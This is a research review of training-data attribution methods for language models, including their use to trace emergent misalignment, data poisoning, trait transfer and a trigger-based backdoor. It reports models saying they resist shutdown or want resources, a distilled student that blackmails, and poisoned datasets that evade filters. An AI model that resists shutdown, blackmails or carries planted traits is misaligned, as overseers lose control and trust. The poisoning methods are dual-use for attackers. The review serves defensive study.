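In the 52-billion-parameter model, a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert ranked just below the novel about a spaceship's computer for influence on the assistant's refusal to be shut down. Both share the reply's theme of wanting to go on living. One of the top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model was a news article about a coalition government with "no right to continue existing", which shares words with the reply but not its subject.

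Other queries showed the same change. One asked how many clips Natalia had sold to her friends. A high-scoring sequence for the small model was a legal document about the clips on a lift cable, while one for the large model was a worked calculation of an average number of friends. For queries about simple facts, model size mattered less, and even the small model's top sequences often contained the needed information.

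A test with translated queries gives stronger evidence, because shared words can't easily explain the results. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences that most influenced the shutdown query, and the ten that most influenced a query about what water is made of. They then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

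None of this involved retraining. The larger models' gradients may simply match meaning better, as may also be the case with TrackStar's better results on larger models. The choice of examples may also make the pattern look neater than it is. The researchers set aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they don't know whether those scores were errors. They also sometimes printed the second-, third- or fourth-ranked sequence instead of the first.

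The results also cover only pretraining. A larger, fine-tuned assistant wrote many of the replies, but the influence scores came from smaller pretrained models and did not cover the attention layers. The scores can suggest which texts made a reply possible, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

When asked about its goals, an early assistant said that it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources. The training sequences that most influenced this response in the large model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which suggests imitative role-play rather than planning. Grosse and colleagues call this weak evidence, because if a model had learned to plan from a huge number of documents, each one might still have a low influence score.

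### Layers differ in the matches they favour

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so an influence score can be split into each layer's contribution. Averaged over 50 queries, influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread about evenly through the network. For famous quotations and simple facts, however, it was concentrated in the upper layers, and for maths, code and translation it was mostly in the middle layers.

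Grosse and colleagues also ranked sequences using only the lower, middle or upper layers. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper layers both named the index. The top sequence for the middle layers didn't mention it, but discussed other economic indicators such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence. A method that uses only the last layer could therefore miss the more abstract matches.

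This finding also relies on researchers' reading of the texts. It shows where the gradients of two texts align, but doesn't establish that the model stores abstract knowledge in its middle layers. To test that, researchers would have to change those layers and measure what the model loses.

### Facts in reverse order have almost no influence

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" almost always mentioned the office before the name. They tested this pattern with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff".

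Sentences that put the office before the name had high influence scores across many wordings. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" scored much lower, and deleting the office from it made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order had a similar effect in translation. Putting the Mandarin before the English usually cut a sequence's influence on an English-to-Mandarin query by a factor of ten or more. In one example the score fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

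The proposed explanation is that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the exact words to predict. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent the name and how the upper layers produce the office. Answering the query requires lower layers that represent the office and upper layers that produce the name.

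In this experiment the researchers changed the sentences but didn't train on them. Influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so they could miss a slower kind of learning that works in both directions. Later training experiments make that possibility less likely, at least for fine-tuning. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that training on "A is B" did not raise the probability of the right answer to questions in the reverse order, and that larger models did no better.

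The failure, however, depends on how the model is trained. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts in one order. It almost never answered reversed questions correctly, but a different mixture of training data raised its success rate to 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training objectives that let a model fill a gap using the words on both sides. These overcame the failure only if training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, which fits Grosse and colleagues' explanation.

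### Reasoning questions share documents, while factual questions don't

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how models draw on pretraining data for reasoning and for facts. They used Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For reasoning, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line between two points.

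The researchers correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. A document that made the working for one slope question more likely tended to do the same for slope questions with other numbers. They found such correlations in three of the four combinations of model and task. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, so each fact seemed to depend on its own set of documents.

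Slope questions also have similar wording, which could produce a correlation by itself. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. They acknowledge that the layout of the working explains some of the remaining correlation.

For each question, they then used a stronger language model to search the 500 highest-scoring documents for the answer, and checked its finds by hand.

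| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. Among the reasoning questions, the absence of answers from the top 500 documents is most informative for arithmetic. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but none of those documents were in the top 500. For slopes and equations, the same search found answers to only three steps, so answers may be missing from the top 500 because they are very rare in the sample.

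The documents that did rank highly often described a method. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were about ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the corpus, but they were similarly common near the bottom, among the documents that made the model's working less likely. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with worked examples in their arithmetic data. So these results don't show that adding more code would improve a model's reasoning.

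The conclusions about pretraining are based on influence scores and on reading the high-scoring documents, since nobody retrained these models without the documents about slopes. Ruis and colleagues did remove high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retrain the 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell further than when they removed random examples or ones chosen by gradient similarity. This supports the scoring method, but not the claim about how models learn to reason in pretraining.

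At least two other explanations are possible. First, the models may rely on rare documents that contain nearly the same problems and that the sample missed. The researchers discuss this but think it unlikely, because answers to simple sums were in the sample and still didn't score highly. Second, the calculation left out attention weights, which may be important for some kinds of reasoning, so it could have missed part of the influence. That could explain the finding that individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The researchers take this finding to mean that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents.

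### Removing indirect evidence for grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find the sentences that contain a construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026) filters those sentences out and looks at what else supports the rule. It also goes further by removing high-scoring sentences and retraining.

The researchers trained five models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by relative influence on the model's preference for a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one. They excluded the sentences that a filter recognised as containing the construction, and called the top 60,000 of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) "indirect evidence". They then retrained each model without these 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order, and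 tested it on new sentence pairs.

For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. For five of the phenomena, there were enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of them as a third comparison. The table shows accuracy for five of the 15 phenomena, with one example of each. Guessing would give 50%.

| Example | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Direct examples | Indirect evidence |
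|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples", not "The dresses crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", not "don't appear" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks", not "at least 5 forks" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | – | 42.0% |
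| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "who criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | – | 6.3% |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for every phenomenon and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the phenomenon whose evidence was removed, but by only 0.3 points on the others.

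The weak effect of removing direct examples doesn't show that they are unimportant, because between 13% and 87% of them were removed and the rest may have been enough.

Shared structure explains more of the indirect evidence than shared words do. The indirect evidence had only slightly more words in common with the test sentences than random sentences did. For the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure how many of the filter's structural conditions each sentence met, the indirect evidence scored a median of 4.7 times as high as random sentences. One test required the model to choose "themselves" after a long subject such as "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". A high-scoring sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same agreement but no relative clause.

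Some of the evidence classed as indirect may be direct. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns recognised only nouns on a fixed list. "Products" wasn't on the list, so a sentence containing "those products" counted as indirect evidence. The researchers didn't check by hand how often their filters missed direct examples.

The very low accuracies also need explaining. At 6.3%, the model consistently prefers the wrong sentence, whereas a model that had lost all its evidence for a rule might be expected to guess. One possible reason is that the researchers removed the sentences that most favoured the right form and kept those that favoured the wrong one. Another, which the paper raises, is that removal changed the model's preferences about the artificial templates behind the test sentences. The retraining shows that the scores identify sentences that affect the test,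 but it is less clear that the models had learned the general rule from those sentences.

### Mapping abilities to kinds of text

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied broad abilities instead of single facts or rules. They asked which kinds of text support social and scientific reasoning in OLMo3-7B, a model with public training data. They sorted a sample of 5.7 million documents by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 groups of up to 10,000 each. They then used TrackStar to score every document against four tests and averaged the scores in each group.

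They grouped the documents because individual scores were too noisy to interpret. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the typical error a hundred times smaller. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all documents of one kind share, such as a bias from their length or layout.

The tests were SocialIQA, on everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, on science reasoning; and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, a test of knowledge. On their project page, Matlin and colleagues report correlations of 0.06 to 0.22 between SocialIQA's 576 averages and those of the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) points out that social science knowledge resembled the STEM tests, so the division was not simply between social and scientific subjects.

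Text about literature, social life and customer support scored higher for SocialIQA, while documentation scored higher for the other benchmarks. The group that scored highest for SocialIQA combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. These documents were short and conversational, like SocialIQA's questions, so similar style could explain some of the score.

HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) checked the scores using unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, it compared unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents with unlearning 1,000 random documents from the same topic, using three random seeds.

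| Test | Average score of the literature and customer support group, in standard deviations from the mean | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents (median, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.00 | 1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.92 | −0.26 |
| MMLU social sciences | −7.31 | 0.17 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.75 | 0.20 |

Only the SocialIQA result is clear. The effect was weak for MMLU STEM and not statistically significant for social sciences. For ARC-Challenge, the random documents did slightly more damage. This intervention therefore provides almost no support for the map of scientific reasoning.

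Even for SocialIQA, the check tests only part of the claim, because both sets of documents came from the same topic. It shows that high-scoring literature documents matter more than other literature documents, but not that literature matters more than, say, software. Like the tail-patch test, unlearning favours gradient methods and can't show what the model would have learned without the documents.

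The averages also don't measure how much each kind of text contributed in total. The researchers sampled roughly equal numbers from each group, but the largest group in the full corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A rare kind of text could have a high average score and still have contributed very little.

Matlin and colleagues repeated the work on two other open models with different training corpora. Unlearning high-scoring documents again had a selective effect, but the kinds of text that mattered differed for each corpus. The link between literature, customer support and social reasoning may therefore be specific to OLMo3-7B and its data.

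## Can attribution find the data behind an unwanted behaviour?

Attribution works best when a distinct part of the fine-tuning data causes the behaviour. In such cases, researchers have removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and found that it showed less of the behaviour. On ordinary fine-tuning data, where thousands of examples may each contribute a little, removal often has almost no effect. It is also hard to express a trait such as malice or flattery as a query, which the investigator must do before scoring any examples.

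### Why one bad answer makes a poor query

The obvious query is the loss on an answer that shows the unwanted behaviour, but this covers every token in the answer, and most of them reflect its subject and wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on biased and conspiratorial opinions. When they asked it how to get revenge on someone, it recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The most influential training text for this answer was about subjects such as legal terms, tax relief and food, which don't explain the violence.

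Suppose the answer's gradient has a component of 5 along a topic direction and 1 along a trait direction, and the curvature is the same in both directions. A harmless training example on the same topic, with gradient (1, 0), scores 5, while a malicious example on another topic, with gradient (0, 1), scores 1.

One remedy is to average the gradients of many answers that show the trait but are about different subjects. If the topic directions are unrelated, the topic part of the average shrinks to about $5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers, while the trait part stays at 1. The two parts are equal with 25 answers, and the trait part is twice the topic part with 100. With five answers, the topic part is still about 2.2, which may be why Kowal and colleagues saw little difference between using one answer and using five. Averaging can't remove anything else the answers all share, such as their format.

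Another remedy uses a judge, usually a second language model, to rate how strongly each answer shows the trait. The rating has no derivative with respect to the parameters, but the answer's log-probability does. The library of Quirke and colleagues therefore uses a policy-gradient loss, a tool from reinforcement learning. It takes several answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to the same prompt $x$, with ratings $r_i$ and average rating $\bar r$. Leaving out some details, the query is

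$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Answers rated above average get positive weights and the others get negative ones. The weights add up to zero, so anything that all the answers have in common cancels out:

| Answer | Topic part of gradient | Trait part | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 1 | 90 | +60 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
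| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Weighted total | 0 | 60 | | |

This works only if the model shows the trait in some answers and not in others, because equal ratings make every weight zero. The query also includes the judge's biases. If the judge rates longer answers higher, documents that encourage long answers will score highly.

### Using a direction inside the model

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, replaces the answer's loss with a measurement inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents text as a vector of numbers called activations, and some directions in this space correspond to recognisable traits. The method has three steps:

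1. Choose a layer and a direction $v$ for the trait. The direction can come from a probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to detect the trait from activations. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The main experiments used "persona vectors", which earlier researchers had found by comparing average activations on answers with and without a trait.
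2. Take an answer $x$ from the fine-tuned model and measure how far its activations $a(x)$ point in that direction, $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$.
3. Use the gradient of this measurement instead of the gradient of the answer's loss.

If the matrix $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, the new gradient is $J_x^\top v$. With a minus sign because the query is no longer a loss, the score of training example $z$ is

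$$\mathrm{score}(z) = -\,v^\top J_x\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The method reduces the answer's effect on the score but doesn't remove it, because the answer still enters through $J_x$. Parameters in later layers can't affect $a(x)$, so the score also leaves out any influence that passes through them.

Two cheaper methods follow from a series of simplifications. The first is to replace the inverse curvature with the identity matrix. The document's gradient is $J_z^\top\nabla_a L(z)$, where $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient with respect to its activations, so the score becomes

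$$-\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z).$$

Replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity as well leaves $-v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. This assumes that training on an example would move the test answer's activations in the same way as the example's own. The vector $-\nabla_a L(z)$ gives the change in activations that would make the training reply more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate that change by subtracting the activations on the model's own reply $y'$ from those on the training reply $y$, for the same prompt $p$. The resulting score is called the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own reply gives an even simpler score, the vector filter.

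| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Uses the loss on an answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Uses $v^\top a(x)$ | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | $v^\top[a(p,y)-a(p,y')]$ | 142 s |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(p,y)$ | 57 s |

The times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, which the last two methods don't need. Those two methods don't need a fine-tuned model either, so a developer can use them before training.

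The two shortcuts can disagree. Suppose one training reply measures 3 along $v$ and the model's own reply to the same prompt measures 2.9. For another prompt, the training reply measures 1 and the model's own reply measures −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, 3 to 1, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, 2 to 0.1. The model's own reply to the first prompt is already similar to the training reply, so training on that example would change the model little.

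### Filtering out the causes of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving malicious advice. Emergent misalignment is a useful test for attribution because the training data looks so different from the behaviour it causes.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. A judge rated the models from 0 to 100 for malice and sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. The researchers ranked the training examples with each method, then retrained the models both without the highest-scoring examples and on those examples alone.

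Removing the examples with the highest attribution scores substantially reduced malice on all four datasets for Qwen, and Concept Influence worked best on each. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the malice score was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with the selected examples.

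The methods that needed less compute were often good enough. Projection difference did best for sycophancy with two of the datasets, and the vector filter often worked well for Llama. But the vector filter sometimes failed to find the examples that caused malice when the training data consisted of wrong maths solutions. One likely reason is that it assumes training moves the activations for very different texts in the same way.

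Jaburi and colleagues (2025) had already applied gradient-based attribution to emergent misalignment, with judge-rated answers as the query. They filtered out the training data that attribution identified as contributing most to the misaligned answers, then retrained. According to Quirke and colleagues, this reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful content, and in some cases more. Because attribution starts from the behaviour, it could also find contributing data that looks harmless, whereas WildGuard is designed to flag text that is harmful in itself.

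On real data, the simplest method, the vector filter, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The malice scale runs to 100, so all these models were fairly harmless, and the experiment provides little evidence about severe misbehaviour.

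### Traits that no single document shows

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's replies, and the student can pick up a trait that the replies don't visibly show. In research Anthropic published in 2025, a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls. This happened only when the two models shared a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned datasets that pass on a trait even between different models. The attack survived 11 defences that act on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

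Distillation can have the same effect without deliberate poisoning. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) trained students on about 20,000 replies from teachers in other model families. One teacher often denied documented facts about subjects politically sensitive in China. A filter found only four replies that touched on such subjects. When trained without those four, the student denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1% before training.

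Stricter filtering didn't help much either. With a teacher that often expressed negative emotion, removing nearly twice as many suspicious replies lowered the student's score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) suggests several possible causes. Some replies may show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect. The signal may also be hidden in unrelated text, as with the owls, or the student may be adopting a whole persona that includes the trait.

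Gradients might reveal influence that a reader can't see, but a ranking is of little use if the influence is spread evenly. Suppose each of 10,000 replies has a true effect of 0.05, and each score has a random error of about 1. The total effect is 500, with an error of about 100, so attribution can show that the dataset as a whole teaches the trait. But the replies all have the same effect, so their ranking reflects only the random errors.

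*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested attribution on the poisoned and clean versions of the datasets from *Phantom Transfer*. The figures below are from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the November post. A teacher model told to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK answered ordinary prompts, and each poisoned reply had a clean counterpart. The researchers replaced selected poisoned replies with their clean counterparts and measured how often the student model mentioned the planted subject.

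| How they chose the replies | Poisoned data after swapping 1% | Clean data after swapping 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 61% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% | 66% |

With no swaps, the poisoned data gave 63%. SwapMagic halved this figure by swapping only 1% of the replies, so either a small share of the replies caused much of the effect or the clean twins strongly counteracted it. SwapMagic was also the best method for adding the trait to clean data, which could help an attacker.

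Investigators may not know which trait to look for. Rosser and colleagues' GradDiff method identifies a planted trait without a description of it. According to Barlark, it returned labels such as British spelling for the UK and Soviet history for Stalin. Kowal and colleagues studied a 33-million-parameter model that produced hostile text after a hidden trigger. Without using any information about the trigger or the hostile text, they found features that had appeared only during the harmful fine-tuning and used them as queries. The resulting scores separated the examples with the trigger and the hostile reply from harmless ones almost completely, reaching 0.946 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

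Both are laboratory cases with planted behaviour. Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues call their test unrealistically favourable, and that their early attempts in more realistic settings failed.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Even when attribution finds relevant examples, deleting them may not change the behaviour. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried many attribution methods on the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open model. The behaviours they targeted included bold formatting, a liberal lean and the phrase "your feelings are valid". For most of these behaviours, filtering out the relevant data had very little effect.

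Replacing the replies to prompts can work much better than deleting the prompts. One of Conmy's teacher models blackmailed almost every time in a test scenario, and distillation raised the student model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 25.8%. After the 4.2% of prompts that involved role-play were deleted, the rate was still 26.2%, but replacing the replies to those prompts with another model's replies cut it to 8.7%.

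In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared these interventions on the same examples. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, where a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. Their query was the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC and selected two groups, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 2.5% each. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the replies to encourage or discourage abstention. Every run used the same data order, and random groups served as controls.

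Deletion and upweighting had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weights by other amounts didn't help. Rewriting consistently moved abstention in the intended direction, usually much further than rewriting random examples did.

The researchers repeated the test on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The next table shows their results, averaged over five safety benchmarks. The unmodified model scored 80.5%.

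| Intervention | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting to encourage refusal | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Rewriting to discourage refusal | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Doubling the weight | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Deletion | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples slightly lowered the result, when it should have raised it if the scores predicted the effects of reweighting. Deleting random examples did more damage than deleting the highest-scoring ones. Rewriting replies to discourage refusal had a large effect even when the examples were chosen at random, so most of that effect came from the new replies rather than the selection. Choosing the highest-scoring examples added about nine points, while choosing the lowest-scoring ones added nothing.

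The rewriting also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples to encourage refusal cut the score from 51.6% to 25.2%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. But the opposite rewriting cut it to the same 25.2%, so excessive refusal can't explain both results.

The influence formula suggests why rewriting is stronger. Replacing example $z$ with $z'$ removes one gradient and adds another, so the query changes by approximately

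$$\frac{\mathrm{score}(z',q)-\mathrm{score}(z,q)}{N}.$$

Suppose an ordinary reply scores 0.1, and a reply that declines to answer the same question scores 3. If we leave out the division by $N$, deleting the example changes the query by −0.1, doubling its weight changes it by +0.1, and rewriting the reply to decline changes it by +2.9. The model has already learned most of what it can from the old reply, but it may assign the new one a low probability, which would produce a large gradient. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting examples to encourage abstention raised their scores sharply and turned negative scores positive.

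The success of rewriting therefore shows that the ranking finds useful prompts, but it doesn't confirm the original scores, which describe the old replies. Many of the selected prompts concerned things that nobody can know, such as the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Luo and colleagues also used a direction inside the model for unanswerable questions to select examples, much like a vector filter. These examples worked about as well for discouraging abstention but worse for encouraging it, probably because many of the original replies already declined to answer.

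The results on emergent misalignment are more encouraging for deletion, probably because of the data. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, half of each dataset was deliberately bad, and the models had shown little of the behaviour before fine-tuning. With an ordinary fine-tuning set, many of the remaining examples may teach the same thing as the deleted ones, and the model may already have learned the behaviour in pretraining.

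### Why a successful removal doesn't validate the whole ranking

Another option is to remove single tokens instead of whole documents. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-GUIDE* that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training documents, and developed a version that scores tokens to reduce toxicity.

The biosecurity test by Quirke and colleagues also worked at this level. They fine-tuned Deep Ignorance 7B, whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its pretraining data, so much of its hazardous knowledge should have come from the fine-tuning. Removing MAGIC's top 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, which is 21 times the 0.003 rise from removing a random 10%. The effect is still modest, since it multiplies the typical probability of a correct answer by $e^{-0.062}$, or about 0.94.

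This test shows that the top tenth, about 13 million tokens, matters more as a group than a random tenth. It doesn't show that the tokens are ranked correctly within that group or within the other 90%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents cause a behaviour and the rest have no effect. If one method ranks those 50 first and another scatters them among its top 100, removing the top 100 has the same effect for both methods, even though the second method's top-ranked document may be irrelevant.

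Random tokens are a weak control because they include many common words and unrelated passages, so a simple search for biology terms might also beat them. The unlearning test on OLMo3-7B used a stricter control, comparing high-scoring documents with random ones on the same topic. For emergent misalignment, Kowal and colleagues removed several different fractions of the data from both ends of the ranking, which tests more of the order.

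A failed removal doesn't prove the ranking wrong either, because the model may still learn the behaviour from redundant documents further down the list.
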